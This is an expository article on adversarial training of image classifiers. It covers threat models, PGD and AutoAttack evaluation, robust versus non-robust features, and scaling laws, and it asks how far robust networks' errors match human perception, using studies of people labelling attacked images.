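# Non-human features that survive adversarial training

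## What adversarial training asks of a classifier

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input pictures. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture a class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "airplane". Its designers train the network on many labelled pictures, adjusting its internal parameters until its answers match the labels. The network may use any pattern in the pixels that helps, and nothing in the procedure favours the patterns that people use.

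An adversarial example is an image deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong although people would not. The alteration is often too small to notice, yet it can produce a confident wrong answer. Adversarial training counters this by training the classifier on the worst alterations that an attack can find within a fixed limit. Classifiers trained this way are called robust, and others are called standard. From 2018 on, researchers around Aleksander Mądry at MIT reported that robust classifiers also seem more human in other respects. How much we can conclude from that resemblance depends on exactly what the training rewards.

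### Threat models and norms

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a truck, and "truck" would no longer be a wrong answer. Researchers therefore fix a threat model, which specifies the kind and maximum size of the changes an attacker can make. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) define it as the set of all valid images z whose distance from the original image x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. An image z in that set is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it any class other than the correct one.

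The distance is usually a norm, which expresses the size of the whole change as one number. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so every picture is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of these numbers. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of all absolute changes. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value change by up to eight steps.

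The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker may make. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 gives a change for which all three norms equal 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows the first change but not the second. An ℓ2 budget of 1 does the reverse, and neither budget comes from a study of what people see.

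### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier's answer for image x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

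Here δ is the alteration, S is the set of alterations in the threat model, and E is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the alteration to each image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the parameters to make this worst loss small. If the value came close to zero, no alteration in S could fool the classifier. The formula guarantees nothing about alterations outside S.

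Human judgment enters adversarial training only through the labels and the choice of S, the set of allowed perturbations, which somebody chose in the belief that people ignore changes of that kind and size. Mądry and colleagues meant S to capture perceptual similarity and left richer notions of similarity to later research.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which in an attacker's hands climbs the loss. One step of the ℓ∞ version is

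xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Suppose one colour value in an image is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, for instance 103. It then computes the gradient ∇L with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign. If raising this value would increase the loss, the value goes up by the step size α, here 2, to 105; otherwise it goes down by 2. All 3,072 values change at once. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit. Two more upward steps would bring our value to 109, but the budget ends at 108, so the projection sets it to 108. After a fixed number of steps, the altered image, still with its original label, replaces the original in an otherwise normal training update. The next time the same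 image is used, the attack starts from a new random point. For an ℓ2 budget, each step instead moves the image a fixed Euclidean distance along the gradient.

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) kept the same step size and ε but took ten steps, so each training iteration needs about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

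It was not obvious in 2017 that this would work, because the loss inside the budget has many separate peaks and PGD finds only one of them. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks were far apart but very similar in height, which suggested that an attacker limited to gradients would rarely do much better than PGD. Training with a large budget on a one-step attack, which takes less compute than PGD, produced networks that fitted that attack but had no resistance to PGD.

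Their robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack. With standard training, a network of the same wide design reached 95.2% on unaltered images.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The 45.8% figure estimates robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Such estimates err on the high side. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a stronger, undiscovered attack could always lower them.

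PGD can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Croce and Hein found that the usual fixed step size makes it stall, and that the usual loss can leave it without a gradient to follow. When a classifier assigns almost all the probability to the correct class, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient had vanished at almost every pixel value. Dividing the scores by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of the defence's weakness.

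Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The others are FAB, which also has full access to the network, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and makes 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence.

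RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it covered more than 120 defences at the time and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, which may come from another attack. By 2024 the top accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was about 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 74% using 300 million synthetic training images. Accuracy on unaltered images was already close to 100%. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still judged that neural networks were nowhere near as robust as human vision.

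A classifier's leaderboard rank reflects how often its answers stay correct under perturbations within the allowed budget, but doesn't show which patterns in the image it uses to reach those answers.

### Robust and non-robust features

That question has its own vocabulary, which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, introduced. They take the case of two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture is, scaled so that its average over the data is zero and its variance one. They then define:

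- A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robust if it still goes with the label after the worst alteration in the threat model: E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it meets the second condition for no γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then reverse it, so that on average it points to the wrong class.

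Standard training doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, since both lower the loss. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because the classifier therefore learns patterns that do predict the label but that an attacker can reverse.

They supported the claim with two experiments on training sets. In one, they rebuilt every CIFAR-10 training image from the features a robust classifier responds to. For each image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the robust classifier's last layer before the output, then gave it the original's label. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt set in the standard way, with no attacker involved. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one.

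| Training | Unaltered test images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard classifier | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the right images thus yields a fair part of the robustness, which locates much of the vulnerability in the data.

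In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image within a small ℓ2 budget until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with errors such as a dog marked "cat" or a ship marked "frog". Yet a network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images when the new labels were random, compared with 10% for guessing. When every class received one fixed wrong label, so that the visible content predicted the wrong class, accuracy was still 43.7%. The faint alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

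Useful non-robust features exist, but they do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that exploit no useful feature. They also cite Gabriel Goh, who found that a small part of the accuracy in the random version can come from robust features that leak into the altered images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* disputes the thesis of Ilyas and colleagues but adopts their definitions.

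Those definitions make no reference to people, but the abstract of the 2019 paper calls non-robust features brittle "and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The inference from brittle to incomprehensible is fair, because if an alteration reverses a feature and people's answers stay the same, people were not relying on that feature. It does not follow that people use any feature that withstands the alteration, and the more hopeful accounts of adversarial training depend on something close to that claim.

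### Perceptually aligned gradients

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) supported this hope with images. The researchers plotted the loss gradient, which PGD follows, to see which pixels most affect a classifier's answer. For standard classifiers the plots looked like noise, while for robust ones they traced edges and other parts of the object. The researchers then ran PGD with a much larger budget than in training. The altered images for standard classifiers looked like noisy copies of the original, but those for robust classifiers took on traits of another class and could often pass for members of it. This property is now called perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that changing an image to raise a class score adds parts that people recognise as that class. Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory".

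A year later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this property to generate and edit images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They started from a blurred random pattern, raised the classifier's score for one class, and obtained recognisable animals and objects. With the same procedure they filled in missing regions, sharpened low-resolution pictures and turned sketches into something like photographs. The classifier they used for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, was right on only 45% of images, so recognisable pictures do not require an accurate classifier. Their pictures scored higher than those of the leading image generator of the day on one automatic quality measure, the Inception Score (259 to 233), but did worse on another, the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better (36.0 to 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues attributed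 the high Inception Score partly to the fact that their pictures are themselves adversarial examples, which tend to make other networks confident too. They also reported, in a footnote that deserves more notice, that an ℓ∞-robust classifier for horses and zebras produced no meaningful translation from one animal to the other, a problem they associated with reliance on the background.

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the hopeful reading. It treats S as a prior, a preference about features that the designer imposes in advance. Small changes within an ℓp budget don't affect people. A classifier trained to be unaffected by them too shares more invariances with people, which should encourage it to use similar features.

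Engstrom and colleagues' main evidence concerns the network's internal representation, the activations in its last layer before the output. They took two unrelated images and altered one until its representation matched that of the other. With a standard network, the altered image hardly changed visibly, so two unrelated images could have almost the same representation. With a robust network, the altered image came to resemble the target, even if the target belonged to a class absent from the training data. If the Image had to stay close to its starting point, it could not match the target's representation, even when the changes allowed were much larger than the training budget. Altering an image to raise a single activation in a robust network also produced recognisable features, and the same ones appeared from different starting images. They concluded that training with a small budget changes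 the representation globally, far beyond the alterations in S.

This is evidence that adversarial training does more than smooth the classifier locally. But much of it consists of pictures for the reader to inspect. The argument is also incomplete, because two classifiers can both be unaffected by every change smaller than 8/255 and still rely on quite different patterns above that size. Recognisable parts may raise a class score while patterns nobody would recognise raise it just as much.

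Later work has qualified the hopeful reading, but it remains a working assumption in research on explanations. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients? (2023)* compared classifiers' gradients with the direction that makes an image more probable under the data distribution. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level and then fell. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) want to show users the smallest meaningful change to a picture that would alter a classifier's answer. They measure the size of a change by the activations of a robust network, on the ground that these agree with human perception. Salvatore and colleagues reported in the same year that even the most robust networks they examined remain severely misaligned with human perception. Evidence can support both positions, because agreeing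 with people on the direction of a change near a natural photograph requires much less than agreeing with them on what belongs to a class.

### Selection by strength

An invented example shows what the adversarial training objective selects for. Suppose a detector separates two classes by one pattern of light and dark pixels. It multiplies the image by the pattern, pixel by pixel, and averages the result. For images in class A, this gives the pattern's amplitude as a positive number, while for class B the result is negative because the pattern's light and dark pixels are swapped.

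If the pattern is faint, with an amplitude of 2/255, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can overwhelm it by shifting every pixel against it by the full 8/255. For an image of class A, the detector's result falls to 2 − 8 = −6, in units of 1/255, and the detector outputs "B". Any reliance on this pattern raises the worst-case loss, so adversarial training teaches the classifier not to use it. If the pattern is instead a coarse texture with an amplitude of 20/255, the same attack leaves a result of 20 − 8 = 12. The detector still outputs "A", so adversarial training does not discourage use of the texture.

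The arithmetic is the same whether the coarse texture is a zebra's stripes or the grass behind it. Whether a pattern counts as strong also depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attacker has to spread the budget over the whole pattern. On a CIFAR-10 picture, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about 2.3/255 per value, so the faint pattern is lost (2 − 2.3 = −0.3). The same pattern just survives an ℓ2 budget of 3 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, where the budget is 1.97/255 per value. Ilyas and colleagues used these two budgets for CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, respectively.

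Theory also supports this. In a simplified model with two Gaussian clusters of data, Ilyas and colleagues proved that training against an ℓ2 attacker blends the classifier's own distance measure with ℓ2 distance between pixels, and that a larger attack budget gives pixel distance more weight. Zaher and colleagues, whose own work builds on robust features, call ℓ2 distance a poor proxy for human perception.

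In a model from Tsipras and colleagues, each input has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time and many weak ones, each barely related to the label. The average of the weak features gives the right answer more than 99% of the time, so a classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy without the strong feature. An ℓ∞ attacker that can change each feature by twice the average size of the weak signals reverses them all, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only their average drops below 1%. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely on the strong feature instead, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attacker. This is desirable if the strong feature is the shape of the animal, but if it is the colour of the background, the training has produced a dependence on background colour that the averaging classifier did not have.

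"Non-robust" and "non-human" are therefore different properties. A non-human feature is a pattern or invariance that affects a classifier's answers but does not affect people's answers in the same way. It may be a pattern that people ignore, or an insensitivity to a difference that people see. Adversarial training can remove such a feature, as it removes the faint pattern, or leave it in place, as it leaves the coarse texture when people do not use it. It can also strengthen the feature, because a classifier that can no longer use faint cues has to rely on the remaining ones.

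If the hopeful reading is right, adversarial training mostly removes non-human features, and a classifier's classes should match ours more closely as it becomes more robust, even on images far from any that the attack produced in training. But the objective may suppress only the features that small alterations can change, and leave to chance whether other non-human features remain. In that case, robust classifiers should agree with people about small alterations but still disagree about much else.

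## Errors within the training budget, checked by people

The best classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues misclassifies about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images under the kind of alteration it was trained against, where adversarial training should do best. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls from 93.68% on unaltered images to 73.71% after AutoAttack, which leaves 2,629 errors in the 10,000-image test set.

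A benchmark counts all of these errors against the network. But an error shows a difference between the network and people only if people would still give the altered image its original label. A limit on pixel changes doesn't guarantee that they would, so Bartoldson and colleagues had people label the 2,629 images.

### The current records

The record has hardly moved since 2024. In April 2026 RobustBench still ranked this classifier first. MeanSparse, an addition to the same trained network, reached 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under a stronger attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images, using a vision transformer instead of the WideResNets that dominate the leaderboard. They evaluated the network themselves, and RobustBench did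 not list it in April 2026. For comparison, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the leaderboard, and a standard network scores 0.0%.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, yet robust accuracy is lower. The record in mid-2024 was just under 60%. Bunzel (2026) surveyed the leaderboard's classifiers in *VanillaBench* and found that the 30 ImageNet entries averaged 46.69%. None of the survey's 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 dates from after 2024.

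### A scaling law for robustness

One possible reason for the standstill is a lack of computing power. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues derived a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the loss from the resources used. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from generators of different quality, which they measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It was 1.65 for the best generator and 35.54 for the worst, and would be zero for images statistically identical to real ones. Their main formula is

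L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

with B′ = B · (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E · (1 + FID)^ε.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. L is a loss that combines errors on unaltered images with a penalty for answers that change under attack. The model-size term A/N^α shrinks as the network grows, and the data term B′/D^β shrinks as the training set grows. E′ is a floor that remains however large both become. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ε = 0.16 and ζ = −0.28. Poorer images raise the floor because ε is positive, and adding more of them lowers the loss less because ζ is negative. The formula predicted the losses well on two sets of synthetic images that the researchers had left out of the fit.

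The record classifier has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an average FID of about 1.75. For these figures the formula gives 0.059 for model size, 0.074 for data and 0.564 for the floor, or about 0.70 in all. A straight line fitted to the training runs converts loss into accuracy under a PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

The calculated accuracy is 73.5%, close to the measured 73.71%. Most of the loss is a floor that would remain even with a network of unlimited size and unlimited images of the same quality, so accuracy would stop at about 83.5%. Perfect synthetic images (FID = 0) would lower the floor to 0.48, which corresponds to 89.8% accuracy, the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict.

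The approach to the plateau is very slow because the exponents are small. Halving the model-size term takes a network about 18 times as large, and halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), even with unlimited perfect data. That is about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the strongest graphics processors of 2024. Training the record classifier took a little over 10²¹ FLOPs, around a billionth as much.

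The compute estimate is good reason not to expect scale alone to solve the problem. The exact height of the plateau is less certain, because it is about 16 points above the highest accuracy the researchers had measured. A second formula in the same paper, in which low-quality data can cause overfitting earlier, has a floor of 0.52 at FID = 0, which the same straight line converts to an accuracy of about 87%. The fit also didn't include any transformers.

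A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula or from the task itself. If some changes within the budget destroy the evidence for an image's label, no classifier can get every image right.

### What people saw in the attacked images

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, in batches of 100 and at their own pace over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the unaltered versions. OpenAI's GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

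On average, the three people gave the original label to 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, and it fell by at least 21% for each person. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly classify all 7,371 attacked images that the network had classified correctly. Adding the average of 1,675 correct human answers on the remaining images gives 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would reach 85.31%.

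They then called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. They did not accept a single correct answer with low confidence, because raters sometimes guess right. If four raters choose at random among ten classes, at least one picks the correct label about 34% of the time, but two or more do so only about 5% of the time.

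By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues describe 39% of the invalid images as "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. The attack had added traits of birds, deer or dogs to these images, making one horse look like a dog, for example. The other invalid images were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object.

The deceptive images are good evidence for the hopeful reading of adversarial training. The attack searched only for changes that would mislead the network, and it found changes that mislead people in the same way. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo had already reported that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on standard networks. This classifier must therefore recognise dogs at least partly by features that people also use.

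### Dividing the error

The sorting divides the network's 26.29 percentage points of error as follows.

| Result under AutoAttack | Images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 7,371 | 73.71% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.02% |
| Network wrong, image invalid | 727 | 7.27% |
| – of these, deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |
| – of these, ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |

The 7.27 points are not evidence of non-human features, because people couldn't identify the correct label in those images either. The other 19.02 points can count as evidence, because people could still recognise the object when the network misclassified it. The classifier made these errors, 72% of the total, even though it was trained against exactly this kind of alteration.

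The 19.02 figure, however, may include errors that the attack did not cause. The network classifies 93.68% of the unaltered images correctly, so 632 of the 2,629 errors existed before any attack. Bartoldson and colleagues do not report how many of these 632 were on valid images. If all of them were, the attack would account for only 12.7 of the 19.02 points. An ordinary mistake on an easily recognised image may also come from a non-human feature, but it is not evidence about the effect of small alterations. Such mistakes are not inevitable on CIFAR-10, where the best standard classifier in Bunzel's survey reaches 99.5%. The survey's robust classifiers average 12.0 points below that, and 7.6 points below standard networks of the same or a similar design.

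The validity rule is also lenient, since the average human rater was right only about 83% of the time on the images that pass it. Subtracting the network's accuracy (73.71%) from average human accuracy (90.46%) avoids the rule and gives a gap of 16.75 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273 images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49% and average human accuracy, estimated in the same way, rises to 96.46%. The gap is then 16.97 points, practically the same as before. Invalid images make 100% an unreasonable expectation on this test, but they do not explain why the network does so much worse than people.

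### How well the human figures hold up

Three raters from the team that ran the study are a weak basis for a precise number. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably made them better at recognising its tiny images than people unfamiliar with the dataset. They also knew the images had been altered, and the web page they used showed a running score of their accuracy and their agreement with the network. This could have made them more suspicious of what they saw. These influences have opposite effects, and the study can't measure either. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could repeat the test.

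The validity rule also uses only answers to the attacked images. Some of the originals may already have been hard to recognise, in which case the count of 727 overstates the attack's effect.

The figure of 90.46% is an upper estimate for two reasons. First, AutoAttack chose every alteration to mislead this particular network, and people only looked at the results. Measuring people's robust accuracy in the strict sense would require searching for the worst alteration for each rater, which nobody did here. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their numbers do not describe people under attack. Second, the assumption that people would get all 7,371 other images right is favourable, since every 1% of those images they missed would lower the average by about 0.7 points.

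This weakens Bartoldson and colleagues' view that the human figure and the predicted plateau support each other. The plateau describes classifiers that are each tested on the alterations that are worst for them, whereas the human raters saw alterations made to fool a network. The match to within one percentage point is probably partly luck, especially since the second formula puts the plateau nearer 87%.

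This problem does not affect the division into valid and invalid images, which depends only on whether an image still shows its label, regardless of the attack's target. But the 727 images come from attacking one network. An attack on another classifier would alter the images differently and probably produce a different list, so a benchmark cleaned in this way would need new human ratings for each new top-scoring classifier. A classifier with more human features might even have a larger share of invalid images among its errors, because an attack would more often have to change what people see to succeed.

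Later evidence on invalid images is thin. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes a lecture at which he showed the audience two attacked images. The attacks had changed his own defence's answers from "house" to "road" and from "sea" to "mountain". The audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same wrong answers. Both images stayed within 8/255, unlike those in the rival evaluation that the note mainly corrects, where alterations grew to as much as 160/255 because each round of the attack started from the already altered image. The lecture results suggest that deceptive images are not peculiar to one classifier, but two examples picked by the defence's inventor cannot show how common such images are.

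*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a much larger survey, in which 330 people judged whether an image had been altered at all, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. This is a different question, because a person can notice the noise on a picture of a horse and still see a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues do not settle how much invalid images affect the ImageNet benchmark, so their study cannot show how much of the best classifiers' roughly 40 points of error there comes from invalid images and how much from the classifiers' own mistakes.

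Invalid images can also arise during training. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step PGD attack from their training procedure to one image of a horse, and the altered image looked to people like a dog, or like something between the two. They call this finding preliminary and do not say how often it happens. Adversarial training keeps the label "horse" for such an image, so it raises the loss if the network answers "dog", even when people would give the same answer.

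## Perturbations larger than the training budget

The errors that Bartoldson and colleagues sorted all came from perturbations within 8/255, the budget used to train their classifier. The min-max objective does not constrain a classifier's behaviour beyond that budget. Two classifiers that agree on every image within it have the same loss, even if one fails when colour values change by 9/255 and the other fails only when they change by 30/255.

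The light-and-dark detector from the first section can be robust to attacks only slightly larger than the training budget. Suppose its pattern has an amplitude of 9/255. An attack at 8/255 reduces the result to 9 − 8 = 1, and the detector still outputs "A". A larger result would lower the usual loss further, but the network can get the same benefit by multiplying its scores by a large constant, which turns a result of 1 into a confident answer. An attack at 10/255 then reduces the result to −1, and the detector gives the wrong answer with high confidence. If the amplitude is 20/255, the detector gives the right answer for attacks up to almost 20/255, even without training against attacks that large. How far robustness extends past the budget therefore depends on the patterns in the data and has to be measured.

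### Accuracy at twice the budget

Addepalli, Jain and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 and at 16/255 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), and attacked them at both budgets. The table shows results for PGD training, described above, and for TRADES, which trains the network to classify the unaltered image correctly and to give the altered image a similar output. The gradient attack is a stronger variant of PGD that runs for 100 steps.

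| Training method and budget | Unaltered images | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 8/255 | 81.12% | 49.03% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.66% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.63% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES, 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.64% | 10.10% | 18.87% |

In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), accuracy falls about as fast just beyond the training budget as within it, even though the paper describes adversarial robustness as "highly budget-specific". The network in the first row loses 32 points between 0 and 8/255 and another 33 between 8/255 and 16/255. A WideResNet in the same study starts higher and declines similarly, from 85.36% to 56.34% to 23.74%. These networks are well below today's record. The record classifier would presumably do better at 16/255, but it wasn't trained for perturbations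 that large either.

The size of the drop also depends on the attacker. *RobustBlack* (2024) covers black-box attacks, which have no access to the network's parameters. Even at extremely large budgets, only one of them, TREMBA, succeeded more than 30% of the time against adversarially trained networks. This is reassuring about black-box attackers but provides little evidence about the worst case, because a weak attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

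Training at 16/255 is a poor remedy. With PGD, it raises accuracy at 16/255 by 11 points but lowers it by 16 points on unaltered images and slightly at 8/255. With TRADES, it lowers accuracy in every column, including 16/255. Accuracy on unaltered images falls steadily as the training budget grows. In *SORA* (2026), a study of forms of adversarial training that need less compute, one such method reached 87.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images when trained at 4/255, 79.1% at 8/255, 69.4% at 12/255 and 61.2% at 16/255.

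Addepalli and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a picture of a frog. At 16/255 the attack makes the frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog", so the network has to ignore features that distinguish real frogs from real deer. Bartoldson and colleagues noticed the same conflict with a horse at 8/255. Such conflicts can only become more common as the budget grows.

### Changes that people see and changes they do not

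Every classifier must fail at some budget. With 128/255, an attacker can move every colour value to the middle of its range and turn any photograph into the same grey square. Neither a classifier nor a person who sees only grey squares can be right about more than one class in ten. As at 8/255, an error therefore counts against the network only if people would still give the image its original label.

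Addepalli and colleagues give this problem a vocabulary. They write O(x) for the label that a person would probably give to image x, and call the imagined person the oracle. The images within the budget then fall into two sets:

- Oracle-Invariant images keep the person's answer: O(x̂) = O(x).
- Oracle-Sensitive images change it: O(x̂) ≠ O(x).

An ideal classifier would keep its prediction on every Oracle-Invariant image and change it to match a person's new label on every Oracle-Sensitive one. Addepalli and colleagues set no requirement for images that people can't label.

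The budget at which a label changes varies from image to image, and Addepalli and colleagues hypothesise that contrast is an important factor. In their examples, high-contrast images stay recognisable at budgets where low-contrast ones already show something else. This is to be expected, since erasing an outline that differs from its background by 20/255 takes a much smaller change than erasing one that differs by 150/255. For SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, many of them low in contrast, Addepalli and colleagues set the limit for invisible changes at 4/255 instead of 8/255.

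People cannot label every altered image during training, so Addepalli and colleagues use the type of attack as a stand-in for human judgment. Gradient attacks on a robust network tend to add parts of another class, and the researchers treat the resulting images at large budgets as Oracle-Sensitive. Square Attack and the similar Ray-S only query the network's outputs, and the images they produce seem to keep their original labels.

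If we accept this division, we can estimate how much of the drop in accuracy at 16/255 comes from the network's errors rather than from images that really changed class. The WideResNet classifies 85.36% of unaltered images correctly and 30.87% after the two query attacks, so it loses about 54 points on images that people should still recognise. The full AutoAttack, which includes gradient attacks, lowers its accuracy to 23.11%. Images that really changed class account for at most this further drop of about 8 points.

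However, the division is based on example images, not human ratings. Addepalli and colleagues also assume that a perturbation of 8/255 is invisible on CIFAR-10 and leaves every label intact, but people could no longer identify 727 of the images that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked at that budget. The 54-point figure is a rough guess until someone repeats this labelling at 16/255, though the error would have to be large for the network to seem humanlike.

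Addepalli and colleagues designed their training method to reflect the distinction. For perturbations up to 12/255, it works like ordinary adversarial training. Above that, it alternates between two kinds of update. In one, the attack is penalised for changing the network's internal activations, which should keep the object recognisable, and the network has to keep its answer. In the other, the attack can add parts of another class, and the network may move its answer part of the way towards the one it gives for a strongly altered version of the image.

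This method raises the WideResNet's accuracy after the two query attacks from 30.87% to 35.31%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The gain is real but closes only a small part of the gap. The method is also partly circular, because it uses the network's own prediction in place of a person's. If a strong non-human feature changes the prediction, the training treats the image as one that people would also see differently.

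### Altered images that change people's answers

The attack that makes a frog look like a deer makes evaluation harder, but it is also the best evidence that robust networks share features with people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested such attacks on 119 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They altered photographs from nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab, using four versions of ResNet-50. One version was standard, and the other three had been adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

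Some perturbations only had to make the network misclassify the image, while others had to make it choose a particular one of the eight wrong categories. Participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and then chose one of the nine categories. The researchers used simple extra trials with circles and triangles to estimate how often each participant answered at random, and corrected for it.

Alterations designed with the standard network hardly affected people at any budget up to 30. At a budget of 30, alterations designed with the robust network trained at 3 stopped people from naming the original animal in about 90% of answers. When these alterations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The standard network's targeted alterations had no such effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same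 budget. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

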